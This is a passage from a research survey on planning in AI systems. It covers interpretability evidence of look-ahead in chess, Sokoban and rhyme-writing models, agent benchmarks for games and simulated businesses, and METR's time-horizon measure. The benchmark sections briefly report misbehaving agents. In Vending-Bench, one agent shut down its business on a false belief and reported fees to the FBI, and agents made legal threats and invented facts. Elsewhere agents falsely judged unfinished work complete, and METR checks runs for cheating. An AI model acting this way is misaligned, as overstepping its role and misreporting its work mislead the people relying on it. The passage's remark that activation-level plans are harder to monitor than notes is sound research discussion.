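In the running-sum test, models given a complete plan still fail when it is long enough, so Apple's finding that models fail on long Tower of Hanoi puzzles is not by itself evidence that they couldn't work out what to do. Sinha and colleagues note that the models Apple tested made many correct moves before their first mistake, which suggests that they knew the plan but made a mistake carrying it out.

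If so, changing how a system carries out its steps should help even when the plan stays the same. *LEAD* (2026) reports that breaking long puzzles into separate small steps makes models much more reliable. Just shortening the text the model sees helps less, so the benefit seems to come mainly from isolating each step. In the Google rewrites described earlier, a script similarly gave the AI tool one component at a time.

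A model that can add 2,000 numbers has not shown that it can choose a plan, because the task supplies the words in the right order and no step rules out a later one. The same model might still delete the old database before anything has switched to the new one. Sinha and colleagues describe progress on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

Some failures come from bad choices that better execution would not fix. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) studied models that reason one step at a time in settings where every action has a predictable result. These models often made a short-sighted choice early and rarely recovered from it. When the system compared whole sequences of actions before choosing, it stayed on a correct path for longer and recovered more often.

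The two abilities also limit each other. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) derives theoretical conditions under which a model can reliably carry out a supplied plan, but points out that this doesn't establish that the model could find one. If a system chooses a workable plan 60% of the time and carries out such a plan correctly 95% of the time, it succeeds in 57% of cases, and perfect execution would raise this only to 60%. The study also shows that a longer plan can have a better reliability guarantee than a shorter one if its steps are easier to get right. The double-writing stage of the migration also adds steps to improve reliability, and recognising that they are worthwhile is part of planning.

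## Evidence of planning inside neural networks

A system can complete a long task out of learned habit, without planning. For example, a chess network that gives up a knight to force checkmate may have looked ahead to the mate or recognised a pattern that often wins. Researchers often can't tell which happened from the outputs alone, so they have begun to examine the computation inside the network.

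### Probes and interventions

As a neural network processes an input, it produces intermediate numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a small formula that researchers train to predict a fact from these numbers, such as where a chess piece will land two moves later. If the probe does well on new examples, the activations contain information about that fact. But the probe might have learned to work out the answer itself, so researchers keep it simple and compare it with a probe trained on the raw input or on the activations of a network with random weights.

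Even an accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe detects. Huang and colleagues trained probes on the activations of language models to predict whether a proposed answer to a planning question was valid. The probes were right 66% of the time on average, compared with 50% for the models' own judgements. The probes had the advantage of being trained with the correct answers, but the gap suggests that some useful information in the networks never reached their output.

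An *intervention* tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers change some activations while the network is running and check whether the output changes as it should if the network is using the supposed plan. In *activation patching*, they copy in activations from a run on a different input. In *steering*, they add to the activations a set of numbers that represents something specific, such as a rhyme. Almost any large change can disrupt a network, so a good experiment also measures the effect of similar changes that should not matter.

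### Looking ahead in chess

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero, a program that combines a network with tree search, as AlphaZero does. They removed the search, leaving only the network, which rates every legal move in a single pass through its layers. The network alone has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

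Leela's network has a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could test whether the landing square of a future move affects the choice of the present one. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version did not. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. They also made a slightly altered version of each puzzle's board that changed Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network.

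They then ran Leela on the original board but replaced one square's activations with those from the altered board. In the example, that square would be h4, where the rook lands on the third move (counting each player's moves separately). Across all the puzzles, replacing the activations of the third move's landing square in the tenth layer lowered the log odds of the correct first move, ln(p/(1 − p)), by an average of 1.88, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the first move's landing square, even the most influential other square lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to about 37%.

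Jenner and colleagues also found a connection that often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first's. They cut it by setting one number to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the effect was still large enough to lower a 50% probability to 18% or less. A probe predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random settings.

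This is strong evidence that Leela uses information about a later move when it solves such puzzles. However, the researchers chose puzzles likely to require looking ahead and followed only one line of play in each, so the experiment doesn't show that the network compares alternatives. Leela's training may also have encouraged looking ahead, because the network learned to imitate the results of tree searches by an earlier model.

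In a follow-up study, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and consider several sequences of moves, though this depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests on puzzles where Leela's learned preferences override its look-ahead when it chooses a move.

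### A map of future moves in Sokoban

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban by trial and error, with no search program to imitate and no separate world model. It solved 97.3% of new levels. Its network has a memory and runs three rounds of computation before each move.

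The researchers guessed that the agent might store its plan as a map giving, for each square, the direction in which a box will next leave it, or "never" if no box will. A similar map would cover the agent's own path. In each layer, the network has 32 activations per square. For each of the five possible answers (four directions and "never"), the probe learns 32 weights, multiplies each activation by its weight, and adds the results. It then picks the answer with the highest total.

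These small probes predicted the agent's later behaviour far better than probes given only the board. Other probes, trained to predict the agent's action a given number of steps ahead, did only slightly better than their board-only counterparts. The agent therefore seems to store routes across the board rather than a numbered list of moves.

As it computed, the agent extended several routes at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. It sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one that worked.

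To test whether the agent follows these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route to the same place. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations of squares on the short route, and the weights for a direction to those at the start of the long one. Doing this in the last layer made the agent solve the level by the long route in 98.8% of cases when they altered its own path, and in 80.6% when they altered a box's path. Changes of similar size taken from untrained probes succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases, respectively.

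The agent also performed better when it had time to compute before moving. When the researchers made it stand still for the first five steps, its stored routes became more accurate. They then designed 200 levels in which pushing the nearest box directly onto its target blocks a corridor leading to another box. The agent solved none of these when it could move immediately, but solved the vast majority when it had to wait first. A fixed response to each position could not explain this, because the board stayed the same while the agent waited.

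In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network of the same design and found similar routes represented inside it. Their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. The network sometimes walked in circles before a push it couldn't undo, which gave it more time to compute.

On hard levels, changing a stored box direction had the intended effect in only 49% of cases on average. The figure rose to 82.5% when the researchers tried every alternative direction and counted a success if any of them worked without causing an obvious dead end. When they stopped intervening, the network usually replaced the inferior plan with a better one.

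The two teams disagree about whether these networks search. Bush and colleagues think the growing routes closely resemble a search from both ends of the problem. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network chooses between competing plans by assigning them values, but they have low confidence in this conclusion. There is strong evidence that the networks form plans and act on them, but the evidence that they compare plans is much weaker because it consists mostly of individual examples in which a route changed.

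### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Leela and the Sokoban agents each learned a single game. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers looked for planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a general-purpose language model, by having it complete rhyming couplets. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found activations representing "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This suggests that the model considered possible rhymes in advance rather than only when it reached the end of the line.

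When they suppressed the activations for "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The new line no longer compared his hunger to an animal, so the planned word had influenced the words leading up to it. The researchers also inserted "rabbit" or "green" into 25 random poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. After a first line about moonlight, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". They found planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, either because their method missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

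In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) object that this evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model, which outsiders can't check. They tested 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they took the difference between its average activations on lines with each rhyme and added 1.5 times that difference at a single token near the end of the first line. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as reliably as they normally rhymed. Steering changed Gemma 2 9B's second line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

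If altering a model's activations at the last word of the first line produces a new rhyme, that alone is weak evidence of planning, because the same would happen in a model that attends to that word only when it produces the rhyme. Maar and colleagues therefore examined the words leading up to the rhyme. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. Every model filled in a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the line had already made that rhyme more likely.

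The open models differ in where they store the rhyme. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used probes and found that the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models have information about the coming rhyme at the line break. They then replaced the activations there with those from a poem with a different rhyme. Gemma 3 27B switched to the new rhyme 63% of the time in the most affected layer, while Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B almost never did. Those two models changed their rhyme only when the researchers replaced the activations at the last word of the first line, so they were not using the information that the probes found at the line break.

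The look-ahead in these experiments is short, because the rhyme comes on average about eight tokens after the line break. The look-ahead also depends on the task. In ordinary text, Ma and Rui could predict the token eight places ahead no better than they could from overall word frequencies.

### Long tasks without written reasoning

Outside researchers can't usually inspect the activations of the most capable models, but they can test how these models perform when they must answer without writing out their reasoning. In September 2026, a group of researchers did this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Their main estimate used 31 tests on which the model had to answer with a single token. Using estimates of how long each question would take a person, they fitted a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as this time increases, much as METR does for its own time horizon. The model's time horizon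 without written reasoning is the time at which the curve reaches 50%. The same method had given an estimate of about three minutes for the earlier GPT-5.5, with a range from under one minute to about an hour.

Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 tests in the full collection, including some with long questions, so the curve barely fell. Fitting it to the 31 single-token tests gave a time horizon of 150 minutes, with an enormous margin of error. The researchers therefore added ten invented tests with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would score zero on all of them. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes. Leaving out the tests that Astra had nearly mastered gave about nine minutes instead. The researchers think the true figure is probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

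They also repeated the calculation many times on random resamples of the data, with different numbers of invented tests:

| Invented tests, all scored as zero | Median estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 hours | 13 minutes to no upper limit |
| One, at 32 hours | 1.6 hours | 11 minutes to 219 hours |
| Three, at 4, 8 and 16 hours | 43 minutes | 10 minutes to 5.1 hours |
| Ten, from 2 to 96 hours | 21 minutes | 8 to 57 minutes |

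A score of zero is plausible for a 32-hour task, but less so for a two-hour one. One critic argued from the real results that Astra might succeed on 60% of tasks that take people two to four hours. If so, the invented tests make the estimate far too low. The results show a large improvement over GPT-5.5, with Astra doing at least as well on 33 of the 37 tests and scoring 19.5 percentage points higher on average, but they don't support a precise time horizon.

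Extra computation helped Astra even when the added text was meaningless. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt raised its score on competition mathematics by about 12 points, from 77%. This resembles how the Sokoban agent improved by standing still, but it doesn't show what Astra computed. On a test of strategic scheming, a shorter list of numbers lowered Astra's score.

A person may spend much of a 20-minute task reading, recalling facts or calculating, so a time horizon of 20 minutes would not mean that Astra can plan 20 minutes ahead. Astra's time horizon was about 17 seconds on the Tower of London, a planning puzzle similar to the Tower of Hanoi. It was 2.6 hours on a test of spotting sabotage in a record of another agent's actions, which requires judging a plan that has already been carried out.

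Researchers have directly found look-ahead of up to about 50 steps in these networks, in a Sokoban-playing network that kept revising its plan. None of these experiments followed an internal plan through hours of work, during which a language-model agent would write thousands of tokens and react to many unexpected results. Whether internal plans can last that long matters for monitoring, which a later section discusses, because people can read an agent's notes much more easily than its activations.

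## Language-model agents in games and simulated businesses

People who run businesses have to plan with incomplete information. They find out what customers want by selling to them, may wait months to learn whether an investment paid off, and often have to change course before then because a supplier fails or a rival improves its product. Researchers imitate these conditions in simulated worlds, where an agent acts, sees part of the result and acts again, often hundreds of times. The agent gets less information than in a PDDL problem, which states every rule and every relevant fact, or a running-sum test, which also supplies the plan.

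The systems trained from scratch on one game also had to handle hidden information and delayed consequences, but they had enormous amounts of practice in that game. A language-model agent usually enters a simulated world without having practised in it. Its score depends on its general knowledge, its harness and any notes it makes along the way.

### Pokémon with different tools

Public attempts at the Pokémon games have used very different harnesses. In these games a player explores a region, trains creatures and has to beat eight gym leaders before the final battles. Few of the decisions are hard and losing a battle rarely sets the player back far, but finishing takes many thousands of actions and a good memory for places.

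In February 2025, Anthropic began streaming Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempt at Pokémon Red. The harness gave the model screenshots, some data from the game's memory, a file for notes, and a tool for walking to a chosen spot on the screen. The model beat three gym leaders, whereas the older Claude 3 Sonnet had failed to leave the first house. But it spent about three days wandering around one cave.

Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, a nearly identical game, that May. Joel Zhang, an engineer not affiliated with Google, had built a harness that kept a text map of where the agent had been and marked the squares it could walk on. The agent could also call on separate copies of Gemini with special instructions, one for finding routes and one for boulder puzzles. According to Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5, the first playthrough took 813 hours, and Zhang kept changing the harness during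 that time. A second playthrough with the finished harness took about half as long.

The two streams don't show which model plans better. Claude had to rely on its notes to keep track of which passages it had already tried, while Gemini could read this off a map. The route-finding helper also took over part of the planning. The games are very well documented, so both models' training data probably included guides to them. Such knowledge mostly helps, but Gemini once spent hours looking for tea, an item the player needs only in the game's remake.

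### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) is a test meant to remove this familiarity. The foundation, a non-profit, set up a studio to invent 135 small games unlike existing ones. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells it what the keys do or how to win. The first level of each game is easy enough to teach the basics, and later levels combine old rules with new ones. The agent has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it, then revise its ideas when the next level adds new rules.

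Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered it for use only if at least two of them finished every level. So when the foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people solved each one, and a typical person might not solve them all.

The scoring compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number a fairly good first-time human player took. If the human needed h actions for a level and the agent needed a, the agent's score for that level, as *Memento 3* (2026) states the rule, is

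min(1.15, (h/a)²)

An agent scores nothing for an unfinished level. In a five-level game, the levels are weighted 1 to 5 in order, and the score for the game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. An agent that finishes all five levels in twice as many actions as the human scores 25%. If it finishes only the first three at that pace, it scores 0.25 × (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 10%.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at the launch in March 2026, at 0.50%. An agent that finished only the first level of every five-level game, as efficiently as the human, would have scored 6.7%. The agents must therefore have failed even most of the introductory levels or taken far too many actions.

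Scores then rose quickly. The ARC Prize Foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 (*Claude Opus 5*). In September 2026, it reported two results from the same day for GPT-6 Astra (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*): 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, and 99.9% with a harness that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. If Astra finished every level with the standard harness, 62.7% would mean that it took about 26% more actions than the human players. With the other harness, it was about as efficient as they were.

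The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. Because the model was the same, the gap between the results suggests that much of Astra's remaining shortfall came from how the standard harness handled the growing record of the game. The 99.9% score is a fair measure of Astra if OpenAI's features help with any long task, since anyone who uses the model would benefit from them. But the score partly reflects the skill of OpenAI's engineers if the features suit these games in particular.

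Before the launch, the foundation had seen the effect of a specialised harness, which researchers had built around a few of the public games. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. In another game, it scored 0.0% either way. The model could therefore read the grid well enough to play, at least in the first game, but the second result shows how poorly hand-made strategies can transfer.

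Training may explain part of the rise since March. A developer could generate thousands of similar games and train a model on them, and the foundation believes something like this happened with its two earlier tests. For example, Gemini 3 used the right colour names for the numbers in one of those tests without being given the code. To make such training less useful, the foundation scores models on 55 unpublished games that are harder than the public ones and mostly use different rules. Memory of particular games is therefore unlikely to explain Astra's result, but practice on similar games still could.

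Most outside researchers have access only to the 25 public games, which *Schema* (2026) and *VISTA* (2026) use to evaluate new kinds of agent. The foundation does not accept scores on these games as evidence of general ability. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

Only actions in the game count towards the score, so an agent can write a program that imitates the game, try thousands of moves in it, and then play the best sequence it found. *Memento 3* describes an agent that works this way and corrects its program whenever the game does something unexpected. This is close to MuZero's search inside a learned model, except that the agent must build its model from a few dozen observations. The score doesn't account for the computation this takes, and testing one frontier model can cost tens of thousands of dollars.

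The test doesn't show how much of the difficulty lies in planning. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five of the public games as short strings of text to separate reasoning from vision, but some puzzles are spatial and have no exact equivalent in text. The games are also short. People finish most within a few minutes, and the foundation's example of a long level takes about 50 actions. Astra's result is therefore strong evidence that a model can learn unfamiliar rules and plan with them, but much weaker evidence about plans that must last for weeks.

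### A vending machine and its breakdowns

Simulated businesses test longer plans. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson gave an agent $500 and a vending machine to run for months of simulated time. The agent emails suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. Each task is easy. The best models usually made a profit, but every model had runs in which it broke down.

Breakdowns often began with a small mistake about a delivery. One agent assumed its goods had arrived because the expected date had come, then failed when trying to stock the machine. It concluded that the business was finished and tried to close it. When the daily fee kept coming out of its account, it reported the charges to the FBI as a crime. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) also lists invented facts, endless repetition and legal threats among the behaviour seen in Vending-Bench.

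These breakdowns resemble self-conditioning, where a model's past errors make new ones more likely, though nobody planted errors to test this. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the breakdowns and when the context window filled up, so forgetting is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Vending-Bench has two weaknesses as a test of planning. Feedback comes quickly, since a price that is too high reduces sales the next day. A language model also plays the suppliers, so an agent can gain from promises that no real supplier would take seriously, as Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) point out in *CEO-BENCH*.

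### One early decision in YC-Bench

In YC-Bench, the agent runs a start-up for a simulated year, beginning with $200,000, eight employees and six possible clients. It accepts contracts, assigns staff to them and pays wages. With the default settings, wages average roughly $47,000 a month, so the starting money lasts about four months without income.

About a third of the clients are dishonest. Once the agent accepts a contract from one of them, the simulator multiplies the work by at least three, which makes the deadline almost impossible to meet. The agent is never told which clients are dishonest and has to infer it from past failures. This requires good notes, because the harness shows the model only the last 20 turns and a *scratchpad*, a page of text that the agent writes for itself.

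He et al. ran each of 12 models on three random seeds, which are numbers that fix the chance details of the simulated world. Only three models consistently finished with more money than they started with. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $1.27 million, GLM-5 $1.21 million, and GPT-5.4 over $1 million. Seven models lost money on average. The order of the top two is uncertain because Opus made only $750,000 on one of its seeds.

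The successful agents gained most from their early choice of clients. Finishing work for a client builds trust, and at full trust the client's contracts need only half as much work. Agents that stayed with one or two clients could therefore take on more contracts each month and build trust faster. They were ahead after about 60 days. Agents that spread their work over many clients never got this benefit but still had to pay higher wages, because each completed contract raised the wages of the staff who had worked on it.

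In one of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs, an early decision became expensive. At turn 7 the agent wrote two sensible rules on its scratchpad: check that the staff can finish a contract before its deadline, and take one contract at a time. But at turn 8 it accepted four contracts without inspecting any of them.

An employee assigned to four contracts works on each at a quarter of the normal speed. Suppose the staff complete 320 units of work a day, which is about what the default settings imply, and each contract needs 800 units within seven days. If the agent accepts the contracts one after another, each takes two and a half days. If it runs all four at once, they finish on day ten, three days late. The company then earns nothing, pays a penalty of 35% of each advertised reward, and loses some of the prestige it needs to win better contracts.

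The agent did not go back to its rules. It averaged more than seven open contracts at a time, and understaffing them caused 41% of its 17 failures. When its balance had fallen to −$3,000, its scratchpad still listed $152,000. The agent had a good plan but didn't carry it out. The instructions may have contributed, because every agent was told to run several tasks at once when possible, although it was also told that this divides the staff's time.

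Several other agents failed to act on information they had. Grok 4.20 noted that it had enough money left for one month, then accepted a contract from a client whose contracts had always failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved the largest number of formal planning tasks among the models Corrêa and colleagues tested, wrote almost nothing on its scratchpad and went bankrupt in two of three runs. Skill at solving fully described planning problems evidently does not guarantee good management over a year.

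He et al. found that scratchpad use was the best predictor of success. This is a correlation across 12 models, and the better models may be better both at using the scratchpad and at running the business. They also attributed 47% of bankruptcies to dishonest clients. That share depends on the simulation's design as well as the agents, since one with honest clients and unreliable staff would have produced different failures.

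### Investments that pay back late

In CEO-Bench, an agent runs a software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It manages the company by writing programs that call 34 tools and search a database of 19 tables. It sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large customers. It cannot see how satisfied customers are or what they would pay, so it has to estimate both from sales, cancellations and posts on a simulated social network.

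Most spending takes time to earn back. If the company spends $60 on advertising to win a customer who pays $20 a month, it needs three months to recover the money, and the customer may leave before then if a competitor improves its product. Research takes days or weeks and may produce little. The agent has to invest enough for the company to grow, but not so much that it runs out of money before the revenue arrives.

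Chen, Narasimhan and Liu ran each of 16 models three times on a single seed and ranked the models by their best run. Only three models ended their best run with more than $1 million: Claude Fable 5 with $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million. GPT-5.5 had $6.58 million at one point in its best run but ended it with $33,000.

The best runs make the agents look more dependable than they are. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt after about 190 days in its other two runs, and Claude Fable 5 went bankrupt in one of its three. Three runs are far too few to estimate how often an agent would go bankrupt, since one bankruptcy in three is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. All the runs also used the same seed, so they don't show how an agent would do in a differently generated market.

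A program with a few fixed rules beat every model, finishing with $15.8 million. It kept prices constant, focused on a few customer groups and adjusted its computing capacity to recent use. The researchers found its settings by trying many combinations in the simulator, a kind of practice the agents didn't get. The result still shows that good returns did not require constant clever changes of strategy. The researchers roughly estimate that the most anyone could earn is $2.2 billion.

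There is some direct evidence that the agents looked ahead. Each week, the researchers asked them to forecast how much cash they would have in four weeks. In the first weeks, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than three of the weaker models. Both also wrote programs to estimate how many customers would cancel and when payments would come in. The researchers counted how often agents used the word "if" in their notes, as a sign of planning for different outcomes, but this count may partly measure writing style.

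To see whether length was the main problem, the researchers cut the simulation to 50 days. No model they tested finished above its starting balance, and they conclude that agents are weak even at coordinating decisions towards a short-term goal. But investments in the simulation pay back late, so 50 days may be too few to recover them. The result would be more informative alongside the best score that a known strategy could reach in that time. Another experiment, in which the researchers removed the competitor, is easier to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better, which suggests that much of its difficulty was keeping up with a changing market.

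### Trips and shopping under a budget

Simulated businesses have so many interacting parts that it's often unclear which decision was wrong. Tasks with a checkable answer avoid this problem. *DEEPPLANNING* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to plan trips of several days and to fill shopping carts, using tools to look up trains, hotels, products and coupons. Some limits apply to the whole plan. For example, if a coupon takes 100 yuan off orders above 500, a 520-yuan cart ends up cheaper than a 480-yuan one, so an agent that picks the cheapest version of each item will miss the best answer.

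GPT-5.2 had the highest average across the two kinds of task, with 44.6% of its plans completely correct. On trips, it satisfied 88.5% of the common-sense requirements, such as realistic travel times, and met all of the user's personal requests in 83.3% of tasks, but only 35.0% of its trip plans were completely correct.

Simple compounding of errors would produce a drop of about this size, although Zhang and colleagues see it as a sign that agents can't combine correct parts into a coherent whole. The common-sense score covers eight categories. If each had an independent 88.5% chance of being right, all eight would be right 38% of the time. The personal requests would lower this to 31%, slightly below the actual figure.

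The better evidence for their view comes from 140 failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.5 they examined by hand. The most common errors affected the whole plan, such as overlapping activities or a poor combination of items and coupons. Many others involved facts the user had not mentioned, such as when the agent booked four people on a flight with only two seats left. Scores also fell as trips grew from two days to seven.

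### Finding a way around broken tools

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests replanning more directly. Its 327 tasks concern retail customer service. The agent has 1,665 tools but can't see the full list, so it has to search for them by describing what it has or what it needs. An agent that has an order number and needs a refund status might find one tool that converts the first into the second, or might need several tools in a row. Even the shortest solutions need five to nine different tools.

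In the harder version, the researchers block some of the useful tools but always leave at least one route to the answer. A blocked refund tool may return an error message or nonsense, such as a refund status of "tuna". Or the search may instead offer a similar-looking tool that returns the status of the order rather than the refund.

GPT-5.4 answered 51.9% of the tasks correctly without blocking. Its accuracy fell to around 30% when only one route was left, and to 11.4% when that route was the longest. Most of the ten models scored below two-thirds even without blocking. Agents had the most trouble when a tool failed without an error message. Many faults in the database migration would appear the same way, as a query that runs but returns the wrong records.

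Liu and colleagues also found that agents mostly searched forward from the information they already had, often finding a tool they could use next without considering what information the final answer required. Searching backward from the final answer as well would have narrowed the choice of tools. Some failures had simpler causes, such as invalid tool inputs, so the score does not measure planning alone.

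### Ninety minutes at a terminal

In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent uses a command line to work on projects that the researchers have deliberately broken. It may have to repair a program that detects floods in satellite images or reproduce the results of a scientific paper. Most of the score on the 46 tasks comes from hidden tests that use harder data than the agent has seen. Agents get partial credit for finishing parts of a task.

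Grok 4.5 performed best of the 17 models, reaching at least 95% of the available credit on 28.3% of tasks and full credit on 19.6%. Across models, these rates averaged 6.4% and 3.2% respectively. About 63% of attempts earned some credit without passing, so an all-or-nothing score would not have counted a lot of useful work.

In 79% of the unsuccessful attempts, the agent was still working when the 90 minutes ran out. Li and colleagues conclude that agents can take many correct steps but don't budget their time well enough to finish. Some may simply have needed longer. The limit is in real time, so it penalises a model whose provider runs it slowly, and the researchers set the difficulty by giving another model the same 90 minutes. Extra time alone does not seem to be enough, though, since Tencent's Hy3 averaged 176 minutes per task, despite the stated limit, and passed only one.

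In another 19% of failures, the agent stopped early. Li and colleagues call fourteen of these attempts "false finishes", in which the agent had earned at least 75% of the credit but wrongly judged that the work was complete. Seven models stopped on the same legal task with 80% to 87% of the credit and about 20 minutes left. They may all have been overconfident, but the hidden tests could also have checked something the instructions did not make clear.

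### How far the harness changes the score

A change to the harness can alter a result by as much as a change of model, which makes planning harder to measure.

He et al. varied how many past turns of YC-Bench their harness kept in the model's context. Moving from 20 turns to 30 raised GPT-5.4 Mini's final funds by 123%. The same change hurt GPT-5.4, which completed over 60% fewer tasks and never learned to accept a contract, assign staff and start work in a single turn. All four models did worse with 50 turns than at their best setting. A ranking of models made with one setting may therefore not hold with another.

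Chen, Narasimhan and Liu used a simple harness that clears the record at the start of each simulated week and keeps only a file that the agent can edit. They then tried Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the coding tools their developers sell. Both models did worse than in the simple harness and took far fewer actions per simulated day. The researchers suspect that instructions written for software engineering made the agents less active as managers. By contrast, the developer's features helped Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

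The best way to separate planning from memory would be to change one while holding the other fixed, as Sinha and colleagues did with execution. A researcher could, for example, give the YC-Bench agent a perfect list of dishonest clients and see how much of the gap between models remains.

Most of these scores are also for models that now have stronger successors. DeepPlanning's results are for GPT-5.2 and models of its generation, and YC-Bench's are for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. CEO-Bench and Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench include newer models, but not Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra. Scores can go out of date quickly. In CEO-Bench, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 ended its best run with about $71,000, while Claude Opus 4.8 made $2.4 million. In Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, Grok 4.20 passed no tasks and Grok 4.5 passed 13.

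## Measuring by how long the task takes a person

Results from different simulated worlds are hard to compare because they have no common unit. For example, the result is a final bank balance in YC-Bench and a percentage on ARC-AGI-3. METR measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, which puts AI systems released years apart on a single scale. One reason to expect this measure to be informative is that, in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), agents seemed to have more trouble stringing together long sequences of actions than with the knowledge or skill that single steps require.

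### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR begins with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest are as simple as looking up a fact, and the longest take a person more than a day of work. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result. The version METR introduced in January 2026 contains 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks.

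METR pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that there are typically about four attempts per task. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives very slow attempts less influence than an ordinary average would. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable measurement, often because too few people succeeded, and relies on an expert's estimate.

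Each AI model makes six attempts at every task, inside a harness that gives it tools. METR reviews the runs for cheating and then fits a *logistic curve*, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% for very short tasks towards zero for very long ones:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes. The left-hand side is the log odds of success, the same quantity that Jenner and colleagues used for chess moves. A more capable model has a higher α, and β determines how much the log odds fall each time the task doubles in length. Going from one hour to two therefore lowers the log odds as much as going from ten hours to twenty. METR gives each task in a large family less weight, so nine similar tasks count as much as three unrelated ones.

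The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which the curve crosses 50%. METR also reports the 80% time horizon, which is always shorter.

### A worked example

Claude Opus 4.5 was the leading model when METR tested it on an earlier collection of 170 tasks in late 2025. Its estimated success rate was 50% on tasks that take a person 4 hours and 49 minutes and 80% on tasks that take 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

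These two points determine the curve. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and 50% means odds of 1 to 1. Task length doubles about 3.4 times between 27 minutes and 289, and the odds fall to a quarter, so each doubling multiplies the odds by about two-thirds. An eight-hour task is 0.73 of a doubling longer than 289 minutes, so the odds are (2/3)^0.73, or 0.74 to 1, which is a success rate of about 43%.

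The curve is shallow. Opus 4.5's predicted chance of success is one in three on a 16-hour task, but it reaches 99% only on tasks of about seven seconds or less. Neither end of the curve is very reliable, because the collection had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and seven seconds is barely long enough to count as a task.

### A constant chance of failure

Toby Ord's constant-failure model is the pᵗ formula from the theory section, with t measured in minutes of human working time instead of steps. If Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 289 minutes, then under this model its chance of success on a t-minute task is 0.5 raised to the power t/289.

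| Human time | METR's logistic curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 87% |
| 289 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 32% |
| 16 hours | 33% | 10% |

Ord's model has only one adjustable number, a constant failure rate, so the 80% time horizon is always about a third of the 50% one. For Opus 4.5, that would put the 80% horizon at 93 minutes, more than three times METR's figure. On METR's curve, Opus 4.5 fails more often on short tasks, and less often on long ones, than a constant failure rate implies.

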